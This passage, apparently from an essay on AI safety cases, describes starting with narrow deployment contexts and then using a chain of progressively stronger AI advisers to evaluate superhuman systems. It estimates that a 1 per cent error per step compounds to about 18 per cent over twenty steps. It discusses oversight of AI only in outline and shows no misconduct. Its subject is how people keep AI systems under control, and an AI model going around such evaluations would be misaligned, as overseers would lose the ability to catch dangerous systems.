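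A safety case applies to a given context, so evaluators can start with a narrow one. They might first argue only that a system is safe for checking proofs on a computer with no internet connection, then make a new case for each wider use. For systems far beyond human ability, however, they would probably have to depend on AI advisers. People could evaluate an adviser slightly more capable than themselves, which could help them evaluate a stronger one, and so on. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such error in twenty steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Evaluators could reduce that figure by checking each adviser for longer before relying on it, provided their competitors did the same.
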